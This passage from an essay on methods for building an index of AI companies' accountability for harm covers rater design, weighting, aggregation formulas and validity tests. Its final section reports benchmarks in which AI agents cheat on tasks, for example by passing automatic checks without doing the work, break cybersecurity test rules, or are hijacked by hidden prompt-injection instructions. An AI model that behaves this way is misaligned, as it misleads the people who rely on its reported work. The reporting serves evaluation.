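There is also a case for keeping each reviewer's grades confidential, because researchers may depend on AI companies for funding or access to models and might grade less harshly if their names appeared next to an F. But the institute could protect them and still publish the number of reviewers and the spread of grades for each company in each domain. If only two people graded a domain, it might have to withhold the spread, because either of them could work out the other's grade.

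### Language models as raters

Researchers studying companies have mostly used language models for narrower tasks than rating, such as finding and classifying evidence. Wan and colleagues did all the scoring for the 2025 Transparency Index themselves. Deciding whether a company's account of an accident left out a material fact is harder than sorting evidence. MIT's AI Incident Tracker comes closer to a rating task because its model rates the severity of harm, but it doesn't rate how companies respond.

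Language models have one clear advantage over human raters, who remember what they read earlier. A model can score each indicator in a new session, with the company's name removed, so no impression carries over from the last indicator. Removing the name won't always hide the company's identity, though, because a model may recognise a famous accident from the details.

Getting the same score from a model twice shows only that it is consistent, because both runs share the same training and blind spots. Matching the average human score may also be weak evidence that a model is reliable. Jafari and colleagues point out that developers often train and test AI systems on averaged human ratings. If one psychiatrist gave a 4 and another a 2, a model trained on their average would give a 3, which neither thought was right.

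A model's test results on one set of material may not hold for another. In the same study, the psychiatrists disagreed more about a chatbot's limits when judging GPT-5's replies than when judging those of the other three models. Similarly, an AI rater that does well on detailed American crash reports might do badly on a short statement translated from Chinese.

For now, a model is probably most useful as a third rater whose scores don't count toward the result. Two people and the model each score everything independently, and the people recheck any score where the model disagrees with either of them. They should also recheck a random sample of the scores on which all three agreed, in case the model has made the same mistake as the people.

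## Weighting and combining the scores

Once the raters have finished, an index's builders have a table of scores, with a row for each company and a column for each subdimension. To turn it into a ranking, they must put the scores on one scale, choose weights and pick a formula for combining them. The standard guide to these steps is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Builders therefore can't prove that their weights are correct, but they can justify them and show how far the ranking would change under other reasonable choices.

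### Putting scores on one scale

Normalising means converting different measurements to a common scale. The five invented subdimensions don't need it because they all run from 0 to 4 already. Normalising is necessary when an index also includes raw figures, such as crash rates or waiting times.

A popular method, min-max, gives the worst company 0 and the best company 1:

normalised score = (company's value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

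Suppose Company A takes 90 days to answer an injured person's complaint, Company B takes 12 and Company C takes 30. B scores 1, C scores 0.77 and A scores 0. If a fourth company that takes 800 days joins the index, A's score rises from 0 to 0.90, even though A still takes 90 days.

Two other common methods also make each score depend on the other companies. Standardising subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives extreme values more influence. Ranking is not affected by extreme values, but it discards the distances between companies, so one company always ranks first even if all of them perform very badly.

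Fixed goalposts avoid this problem. The builders might decide in advance that 10 days earns full marks and 180 days earns nothing, which would give A 0.53 whichever other companies were in the index. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed goalposts for part of an index that scores 135 countries on how they govern AI. Its policy indicators run from 0 to the highest score the questionnaire allows, not the highest any country achieved. Anchored scales work the same way, so the simplest option for a harm-accountability index is to write anchors for waiting times too.

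### Choosing the weights

| Method | Where the weights come from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every part counts the same | Hides a judgement that all parts matter equally |
| Budget allocation | Experts divide 100 points among the parts | Depends on which experts take part |
| Opinion survey | The public says how concerned it is about each part | Concern can follow the news |
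| Paired comparisons | People say which of two parts matters more, and by how much | Needs many comparisons |
| Conjoint analysis | People choose between imaginary companies | Needs a large sample |
| Principal component analysis | Correlations between the scores | Ignores what matters to anyone |
| Benefit of the doubt | Each company gets the weights that flatter it most | Lets companies ignore their failures |

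Most composite indexes use equal weights, according to the OECD. In the invented example, equal weights give Company A a score of 3.00, Company B 2.40 and Company C 1.40. Builders also have to decide whether to weight indicators or subdimensions equally. If every indicator counts the same, a subdimension with ten indicators has two and a half times the weight of one with four.

Budget allocation suits a harm-accountability index fairly well, because experts can handle up to about ten or twelve items and the index has only five subdimensions. The OECD advises choosing people with a broad view of the subject, so a biodiversity index should consult biodiversity experts rather than bird specialists. For the top level of an index, where the choice is political, it suggests consulting ordinary voters as the experts. The panel for an index of harm should probably include people whom these products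 have injured.

For its first edition, the Global Index on Responsible AI used a narrower panel, its own core team, which gave 80 of the 100 points to what governments do. The current edition gives 60 percent to AI policy, 30 percent to background conditions such as the rule of law, and 10 percent to civil society. Adeleke and colleagues explain that civil society gets little weight partly because the data on it vary in quality. A harm-accountability index shouldn't follow this reasoning, because remedy is one of the hardest subjects to find evidence on, and companies could lower its weight by disclosing little about it.

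Averaging the experts' answers can also hide disagreement among them. Suppose half the panel are safety engineers who give remedy a weight of 10 percent, and half are injury lawyers who give it 40 percent. The average is 25 percent, the weight in the running example. If the other weights stay in the same proportion to one another, the engineers' weights put Company A ahead by 3.36 to 2.34, while the lawyers' weights put Company B ahead by 2.56 to 2.24.

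The order changes at a remedy weight of about 33 percent. Without remedy, A averages 3.73 and B averages 2.27. If w is the weight on remedy, their totals are:

A = 3.73(1 − w) + 0w

B = 2.27(1 − w) + 3w

A and B have equal scores when w is about 0.33. The panel's average weight puts A first, but half of its members would rank B first. A publisher should therefore print the ranking under each group's weights as well as under the average.

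Surveys can include more people, but their questions tend to be vaguer. The OECD notes that dividing 100 points is hard for the general public, so polls usually ask how worried people are about each issue. Paired comparisons are more demanding, because five subdimensions require ten comparisons. But the extra answers reveal inconsistent preferences, such as when someone prefers remedy to prevention, prevention to disclosure, and disclosure to remedy.

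Conjoint analysis comes closest to measuring the trade-offs that the weights in a weighted average are meant to represent. Respondents might choose between a company that reports every accident but compensates nobody and one that compensates people quickly but publishes little. Their choices show how much disclosure they would give up for better remedies.

Statistical methods for setting weights are less objective than they look. The OECD tried several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which compares countries' use of technology. Patents received 17 percent of the weight under factor analysis but 9 percent under paired comparisons. Even within factor analysis, the weight on university education was 16 or 2 percent, depending on how the analyst extracted the factors.

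These methods cause few problems when the parts of an index rise and fall together. For the *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026), which covers 185 economies, principal component analysis gave weights of 36, 35 and 29 percent, and the ranking was almost identical to the one with equal weights. But the parts of harm accountability may not move together, in which case a part such as remedy could even get a negative weight.

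Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each company the weights that maximize its score, so no company can complain that other weights would have treated it better. Company A would be scored entirely on prevention and Company B entirely on remedy, and both would get full marks, while Company C would get two thirds. This ranking would be of very little use to someone Company A has injured, because Company A's score would leave out remedy.

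### Why weight differs from influence

Remedy's influence on the ranking depends on how much companies' remedy scores differ as well as on its weight, so a weight of 25 percent may not decide a quarter of the ranking. If every company scored 0 on remedy, raising its weight from 25 to 90 percent wouldn't change the order.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure the influence of one part of an index with a statistic called the correlation ratio:

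influence of part i = Var(E[total | xᵢ]) / Var(total)

The numerator measures how much the average total varies as the score xᵢ changes. The ratio is 0 if xᵢ doesn't help predict the total, and 1 if it determines the total. If the relationship is linear, the ratio is the square of the ordinary correlation. Paruolo and colleagues applied this ratio to six indexes, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that a part's stated weight was often very different from its actual influence on the total.

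The invented example shows how this happens:

| Subdimension (invented example) | Stated weight | Correlation with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 20% | 0.90 |
| Incident disclosure | 20% | 0.90 |
| Investigation and correction | 20% | 0.97 |
| Remedy for people harmed | 25% | −0.43 |
| Answerability to outsiders | 15% | 0.90 |

Remedy has the largest weight, yet it is the only subdimension negatively correlated with the total score. The other four mostly rise together, and their combined effect on the total outweighs remedy's. This can happen in an index of any size.

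Paruolo and colleagues found that builders often cannot give each part of an index its intended influence by changing the weights, because the correlations in the data leave no set of positive weights that would do it. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (2017) offers further tools for exploring how weights affect an index.

Equalising the domains' influence isn't always desirable. In the AI Safety Index, every domain has a weight of one sixth, but grades for Governance and Accountability run from F to B, while those for Existential Safety only run from F to D+. Differences in governance can therefore separate two companies by up to 0.50 points overall (3.0 / 6), and differences in existential safety by about 0.22 (1.3 / 6). Existential Safety has less influence because nearly every company did badly on it, which is worth reporting and doesn't need correcting with a bigger weight.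 Printing the correlations next to the weights would help readers avoid mistaking one for the other.

### How far strengths can offset weaknesses

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much of a gain on one score offsets a loss on another. If remedy has a weight of 25 percent and prevention 20 percent, a gain of 1.25 points on prevention offsets a loss of one point on remedy. Company A is 0.75 weighted points behind Company B on remedy but 1.10 ahead on prevention, disclosure and answerability combined, so its total is higher, at 2.80 to 2.45. Company C's total is 1.45.

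The OECD points out that people usually intend weights to express importance, but in a weighted average they set how much a high score on one subdimension can make up for a low score on another. Someone who considers remedy the most important subdimension may not agree that good paperwork can replace it.

A weighted geometric mean limits this compensation by multiplying the scores instead of adding them:

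G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₅^w₅

The OECD gives the example of two countries with four equally weighted scores each. One has 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other has 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14. The geometric mean also rises more when a low score improves than when a high one does. Raising one of the first country's 1s to a 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 percent, while raising one of the second country's 6s to a 7 increases its by 4 percent.

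On the invented scores, the geometric mean is 2.40 for Company B, 1.37 for Company C and 0 for Company A, because a single zero score makes the whole product zero. This appears to fix the problem, since the company that offers injured people nothing now ranks last.

But the geometric mean makes the result depend on one rating. If a lenient rater gave Company A a 1 for remedy, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 2.67 and move it from last place to first. The result also depends on how the builders number the scale. If the same five anchors ran from 1 to 5, Company A's remedy score would be 1 and the order would be B, A, C, even though nothing about the companies had changed.

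Adeleke and colleagues met this problem when they tested a geometric mean on countries with many zero scores. They added 50 to every score out of 100, took the geometric mean, and subtracted 50 from the result. On the invented scores, this gives B 60.6 and A 59.9. A larger addition would put A ahead, so the ranking depends heavily on the choice of 50.

The OECD also describes a method that rules out compensation. It compares companies in pairs and adds up the weights of the subdimensions on which each one does better, splitting the weight when they tie. Company A beats Company B on prevention, disclosure and answerability and ties on investigation, which gives it 65 percent of the weight, so it still comes first. This method gives no extra credit for a huge lead in one subdimension, but it also ignores how badly a company lost, so a 0 on remedy counts the same as a 2 would.

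| Formula (invented example) | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.80 | 2.45 | 1.45 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean, scores 0 to 4 | 0 | 2.40 | 1.37 | B, C, A |
| Geometric mean, scores 1 to 5, minus 1 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.40 | B, A, C |
| Lowest score only | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |
| Paired comparison | – | – | – | A, B, C |

Company B ranks above Company C in every row because it scores a point higher on every subdimension. Company A's rank changes from row to row because its scores are uneven.

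Indexes of countries show a similar pattern. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) ranked ten countries on sustainable wellbeing by many methods. A country with a high income and almost no environmental achievement came first under principal component analysis but between eighth and tenth under most other methods. Countries with balanced scores moved by two places at most. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores countries' preparedness for the possibility of conscious AI. Switching to equal weights left its ranking almost unchanged, but using a geometric mean moved Italy from 24th to 29th, mainly because Italy had scored 5 for the readiness of its professionals and 55 for its research.

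### Minimum floors and penalties

A floor is a minimum that a company must reach before its strengths count in full. The invented index could limit any company with a 0 on any subdimension to a maximum score of 50 out of 100. Company A would then drop from 70 to 50, behind Company B on 61 and ahead of Company C on 36. The publisher can explain this rule in a sentence, which is harder to do for a geometric mean, and can print the uncapped score beside the capped one.

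With a floor, though, a small change in one score can change the total a lot. If Company A earned a single point for remedy, the cap would no longer apply and its total would rise from 50 to 76. Builders could reduce this jump by adding a second cap of, say, 65 for companies that score 1. They should also have another pair of raters check every score that triggers a cap, and they should never apply a cap just because raters found no evidence.

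A penalty is a deduction for a particular kind of misconduct. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, countries lose part of their final score if researchers have documented their governments using AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. The deduction is 4 percent of the score for one such system, 7 percent for two, 9 percent for three, and 10 percent for four or more. The penalty affected 35 of the 135 countries.

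Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) call this deduction an accountability adjustment in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*. They say it keeps good performance elsewhere from fully offsetting the misuse. Because the deduction comes at the end, it also leaves the other scores unchanged and lets readers see exactly how much it lowered the final score. These features make the penalty a useful model to test on companies.

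The deduction would probably be too weak. Even the full 10 percent would only reduce Company A from 70 to 63, still ahead of Company B's 61. Only a deduction of more than 12.5 percent would change the order. The steps also shrink, from 4 percentage points for the first case to 1 for the fourth, and a company with four known cover-ups would lose nothing for a fifth. And because the deduction is a percentage, the same act takes four times as many points from a company with a score of 80 as from one with a score of 20.

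Penalties also depend on someone documenting the misconduct, so they miss companies that hide it well. Penalties seem best suited to things a company has done, such as misleading a regulator, while floors are better for things it has failed to provide, such as a way to claim compensation.

### Recalculating the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter grade for each company in each domain and an overall score to two decimal places. Anyone can convert the letter grades back to numbers and average them, and the second column of figures below shows the result. The third column averages only "Current Harms" and "Governance and Accountability", the two domains closest to harm accountability. The last column is the geometric mean of all six domains.

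| Company | Published score | Average of letters | Harms and governance only | Geometric mean, F as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.85 | 2.45 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0 |
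| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Every recalculated average is lower than the published score because each letter grade converts back to the lowest score in its band. For example, domain scores of 2.3 and 2.6 are both a C+, which converts back to 2.3.

This reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Their letters are identical except in Governance and Accountability, where Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai got an F. The F band is the widest and covers scores from 0 up to 0.7, where D- begins. Z.ai's actual governance score could have been 0.6, almost a D-, but its F counts as zero here. The published order rests on the decimal scores, so it isn't an error, but the institute hasn't printed those scores for each domain. Printing them would let readers test other weights properly.

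Even without those decimals, readers can see which rankings depend on the weights. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's are at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are better than Meta's in all six. Few changes in the weights would alter the order of the top three, and those would depend on small differences within a letter grade. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a C+ for Risk Assessment, but OpenAI's score is slightly higher.

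Fourth place is less secure. Meta leads Alibaba Cloud comfortably overall, but Alibaba Cloud scores higher, 1.20 to 1.00, when only harms and governance are counted. Meta might still be ahead on those two domains, because the bands overlap here too. Alibaba Cloud's true average could be anywhere from 1.20 to just under 1.50, and Meta's from 1.00 to just under 1.35. Even a clear lead for Alibaba Cloud would be weak evidence of how it treats people it has harmed, since the governance domain mostly covers whistleblowing.

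The geometric mean gives six of the nine companies a score of zero. Meta, which has one F, scores the same as Mistral, which has five. Counting an F as 0.35, the middle of its band, instead of 0 would raise Meta's geometric mean from 0 to 0.99. The geometric mean shouldn't decide this ranking because it is so sensitive to the value of an F, which is the most common grade.

### Drawing the choices at random

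Testing alternatives one at a time can miss combinations that matter, such as a slightly heavier weight on remedy combined with a harsher formula. The OECD recommends varying all the uncertain choices at once in a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly picks a set of weights, a formula, a scale and a rater's scores, ranks the companies, and repeats this thousands of times. A company's rank interval is the range of ranks it receives. Many analysts exclude the highest and lowest 5 percent of results.

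The result of testing a ranking with different weights depends on how far the weights are allowed to vary. Barr tested the ranking of five industries in the AI Transformation Gap Index by drawing 10,000 sets of weights within five percentage points of the originals. The industries moved by an average of 0.19 places, and Barr concluded that the data, not the weights, determined the order.

The same test would make the invented ranking look just as solid. Company A leads B as long as twice the weight on investigation plus five times the weight on remedy comes to less than 2. If each weight stays within five percentage points of its original value, that sum never exceeds 2, so A never falls behind. A leads in 93 percent of draws if each weight can be anything from 10 to 40 percent, and in 78 percent if the weights can take any values. Builders should base the range on how much people actually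 disagree about the weights, as the engineers and the lawyers do, rather than on a round number.

Three companies are few enough to calculate the results of a fuller test without a simulation. In this invented version, each weight lies between 10 and 40 percent, and every permitted combination is equally likely. The table gives the share of combinations in which Company A beats Company B.

| Formula and scale | A's remedy score is 0 | A's remedy score is 1 |
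|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, either scale | 93% | Over 99% |
| Geometric mean, scores 0 to 4 | 0% | 91% |
| Geometric mean, scores 1 to 5 | 63% | 96% |

To combine these figures, suppose that the two formulas are equally likely, that the two scales are equally likely, and that one rater in five would give Company A a 1 for remedy. The places then work out as follows:

| Invented company | First | Second | Third | Rank interval |
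|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI lab) | 69% | 11% | 20% | 1 to 3 |
| B (robotaxi operator) | 31% | 69% | 0% | 1 to 2 |
| C (humanoid maker) | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2 to 3 |

Company A ranks first most often, but it ranks last in a fifth of the results. These percentages depend on the assumptions, so they aren't the probability that Company A is actually the best. A full simulation would also vary the other 14 scores, which would widen the intervals somewhat and could occasionally put Company C above Company B.

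Sensitivity analysis then identifies which choice causes most of the movement. It uses the same kind of ratio as the test of weights, with the choice in place of the subdimension. For the Technology Achievement Index, the OECD found that the formula for combining scores alone explained about 25 percent of the variation in how far countries moved. Dropping one indicator explained 15 percent, the choice of weighting method 4 percent, and normalisation almost nothing. About half of the variation came from combinations of choices. With equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth using an arithmetic mean and sixteenth using a geometric mean.

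Once the OECD fixed the formula as an arithmetic mean, the weighting method and the choice of experts mattered most. *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* similarly attributes 83 percent of the uncertainty in ranks to the weights, based on 1,000 simulation runs that varied the weights, the data and the normalisation. Builders should therefore decide how far a high score on one component can offset a low score on another before debating whether remedy deserves a weight of 25 or 30 percent.

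The Global Index on Responsible AI is largely a good example of how to publish the results. Adeleke and colleagues print a rank interval for every country. Norway is first in all the versions they count. The index's own choices put South Africa 77th, near the worst end of its interval of 48th to 79th, and China 42nd, near the best end of its interval of 40th to 72nd.

The team calculated 47 rankings and found that geometric means changed the order more than anything else, but the published intervals leave them out. The intervals are based on 13 versions that all use arithmetic means, which the team explained fit the index's own method and are easier to interpret. That choice is legitimate if the builders are sure that strengths should offset weaknesses. For harm accountability, this is the main point in dispute, and an interval restricted to arithmetic means would show Company A in first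 or second place and never in third. A publisher could print both intervals and say which formula produced each.

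## Testing whether the score tracks conduct

Raters can agree on every score and still be wrong about how a company treats the people it harms. Validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Builders can check whether the indicators cover the definition, known as content validity, mostly by argument. The other checks need data from outside the index, such as scores from another index, tests of the companies' products, or records of what the companies did after being scored. Records of later conduct are the most convincing of these and the hardest to collect.

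Nobody has yet built an index of accountability for harm, so the evidence below comes from the indexes of AI companies and from older ratings of corporate conduct.

### Agreement between indexes

If two indexes measure the same thing, they should rank companies in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity. Mushkani plans to test the AI Pluralism Index this way, by checking whether its transparency scores correlate with other transparency indexes and whether its accountability scores are higher at companies with audits and programmes for reporting security flaws. The pilot results include no correlations. The second check would also be partly circular, because companies already earn accountability points for audits and for handling reports of security flaws.

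The published scores allow a test of the two best-known indexes. Eight companies appear in both the 2026 AI Safety Index and the 2025 Transparency Index:

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | Transparency Index | Rank | Gap in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
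| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n companies and a gap in rank of d for each:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) = 0.79

Eight companies are too few to show whether the agreement is as strong as it looks. Fisher's transformation, the usual way to approximate a 95 percent interval, gives a range from 0.18 to 0.96, so the true agreement could be very weak or almost perfect.

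The correlation also depends on which companies are in the table. It would be 0.93 without DeepSeek and 0.68 without Anthropic. Most of the agreement comes from both indexes placing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five. Among those five the correlation is only 0.20, so the overall agreement is little help in comparing Meta with DeepSeek.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real change. Wan and colleagues scored the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, while the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026.

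A good measure should also correlate less with measures of other things. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this argument in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Of the AI Safety Index's six domains, Information Sharing is the closest to transparency, so it should correlate strongly with the Transparency Index. Current Harms mostly covers how models behave and what has gone wrong, so it should correlate less.

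In fact, the order is reversed. Calculated from the published letter grades, the Transparency Index's correlation is 0.75 with Information Sharing and 0.91 with Current Harms. With only eight companies, the difference could easily be due to chance. Also, half of the Information Sharing indicators concern pledges, surveys and endorsements, which are not quite the same as disclosure. But the result is what one would expect if reviewers' general impressions of a company had influenced every grade, and it does not support the idea that the domains measure separate things.

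### How shared evidence inflates agreement

Two indexes can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistakes. Suppose that each index's scores have a correlation of v with companies' true conduct, and that the errors in the two indexes have a correlation of c. The correlation between the indexes is then:

r = v² + (1 − v²)c

An r of 0.79 implies that v is 0.89 if the errors are unrelated (c = 0), but only 0.50 if c is 0.72. Nobody can observe c directly, so a high correlation between indexes is reassuring only if they were unlikely to make the same errors.

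Both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, and both cover system prompts, bug bounties, whistleblowing policies, outside testing and incident reporting. The same companies also tend to cooperate with the researchers behind both. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports for Wan and colleagues and returned the institute's survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did neither. A company that documents its work well and responds to researchers would score higher on both indexes even if it treated injured people badly.

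The institute's links with other groups are closer. The domain that reuses SaferAI's indicators and evidence makes up a sixth of the total score. The indicator that draws on AI Lab Watch's research list makes up about 4 percent, if reviewers weighted the indicators in its domain equally. If SaferAI missed a passage in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might well have missed it too.

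Five companies allow a rough check of how much this matters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all appear in the AI Safety Index, the Transparency Index and the ratings by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. On those five, the AI Safety Index has a rank correlation of 0.90 with both SaferAI's ratings and the Transparency Index. Removing the Safety Frameworks domain doesn't change the order of the five companies, so the correlation with SaferAI stays at 0.90.

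The shared evidence therefore has no visible effect on the ranking. This is mildly reassuring, but with five companies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, so a moderate effect would not show. SaferAI's evidence may also have shaped the reviewers' general opinion of a company, and removing one domain would not undo that.

Builders of a new index could avoid most of the problem by having a separate team gather its own evidence for a sample of companies without seeing anyone else's ratings. Agreement between the two sets of scores would then be much stronger evidence that they track conduct, though both teams would still miss anything the companies had hidden.

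### What happened with ESG ratings

Investors have used ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct for decades, so researchers have been able to test them on hundreds of companies. The results give anyone building an index of AI companies reason to be cautious.

*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016) compared six well-established raters of corporate social responsibility. The average correlation between two raters' scores was only about 0.3. If the raters were equally accurate and their errors unrelated, each rater's correlation with true conduct would be about 0.55 (√0.3) by the formula above.

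Chatterji and colleagues found that agreement between raters remained low even after they adjusted for differences in how raters define responsibility. One rater might exclude tobacco companies, for example, while another judges them on how they treat their staff. Chatterji and colleagues concluded that the ratings had low validity, since raters who agree on what they are measuring should get similar answers.

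*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) explains where the disagreement comes from. It compares the ratings that six agencies each gave the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies. Agreement was weakest on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, which is a concern for an index of accountability.

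Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories and then divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies score the same category using different indicators | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different categories | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give the same category different importance | 6% |

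One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits over working conditions. Two harm-accountability indexes could easily differ in the same way on remedy. If one scored the wording of a company's claims policy and the other scored how many injured people it had paid, a company with an excellent policy and no payments would do well on the first and badly on the second.

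Changing the weights can still reorder the companies within one index, but the ESG agencies would have disagreed about as much if they had all used the same weights. Whether two indexes agree on remedy may therefore depend more on how they measure it than on how heavily they weight it.

The same study found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher in each category. This resembles the halo effect and is one reason to be suspicious of the correlations between domains in the AI Safety Index.

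Agreement between raters is only indirect evidence that a score tracks conduct. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) compared the environmental ratings of 588 large American companies with their toxic emissions and breaches of environmental rules, both before and after the rating. The ratings came from KLD, then the most widely used source, which listed each company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately.

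KLD's concern ratings summarised companies' past records fairly well. Companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more and broke slightly more rules, a statistically significant difference. But KLD's strength ratings did not accurately predict pollution or violations. KLD also did not make the best use of public data, so an investor could have made better predictions directly from that data.

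A harm-accountability index could have the same weakness, because good policies are easier to find than good treatment of injured people. Its builders should test the points companies earn for policies separately from the points they lose for misconduct. If only the lost points predict later conduct, policies should count for less in the score.

In the pollution study, researchers could compare KLD's ratings with an outcome KLD did not control, because American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. An AI index has no equivalent data. Robotaxi crash reports come fairly close, but they cover accidents and not how the company treated the people involved. No public record shows how many people each AI company has compensated.

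### Comparing scores with how models behave

Tests of AI models are a tempting substitute because they produce exact figures on how a company's products behave. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the work. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated and averaged the results. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

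Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own page has the others:

| Model | Company | Cheating rate | Company's AI Safety Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 2.28 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | 2.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 2.01 |
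| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% | 2.01 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | 2.01 |

If Astra, Fable, Neon and Grok represent their companies, the order matches the AI Safety Index except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Four of the 24 possible orders match the index at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. The match is therefore weak evidence that the index predicted the order, even though the institute finished collecting its data more than five months before OpenAI and Google released the models in the first and fourth rows.

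A company's result depends on which of its models represents it. Google's models differ by 54.8 percentage points (8.0 to 62.8 percent), compared with 7.2 points (0.8 to 8.0 percent) among the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose reports are dated six days apart, differ by 10.6 points. If Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google, the company falls behind xAI.

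An average weighted by use would be fairer than picking one model. If people used only Neon and Flash, Google's rate would be 13.5 percent if Flash accounted for a tenth of the use (0.9 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 62.8) and 57.3 percent if it accounted for nine tenths. Developers don't publish each model's share of use, so an index would have to report results for each model or decide in advance which one to use, such as the worst model that a company sells widely.

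Results also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent, compared with 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second at 39 percent, so any OpenAI model in the comparison must have cheated more often. Gemini was at 75 percent and Grok at 78. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem. A model's cheating rate therefore depends partly on how the business using it sets it up.

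UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured cheating in cybersecurity tests, counting a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. An AI monitor checked each attempt for violations, and because it can miss some, the institute describes its figures as lower bounds. A simple count of violations would not show differences in how models treat the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

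Cheating is also only one kind of bad behaviour. Another Gray Swan test measures how often attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. According to Fakti.bg, attacks succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company's rank thus depends on which danger the tester chose. Nvidia helped Gray Swan introduce 12 of the 17 tests, which would matter more if Nvidia's model had done well.

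The larger problem is that these tests measure a model's behavior in staged tasks, not its developer's accountability to people the model has hurt. A company could release a model that almost never cheats and still ignore every complaint about it.

Behaviour tests can still help to validate the prevention part of the index. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents have many chances to cheat each day, so even a low rate of cheating leads to frequent dishonesty. An agent that had 50 such chances a day and cheated 4.1 percent of the time would cheat about twice a day. If a company scores 4 for prevention and its main model cheats in half of the runs, the builders should recheck that score. Prevention carries 20 percent of the weight in the invented index, so even a perfect match between prevention scores and test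 results would leave most of the total untested.

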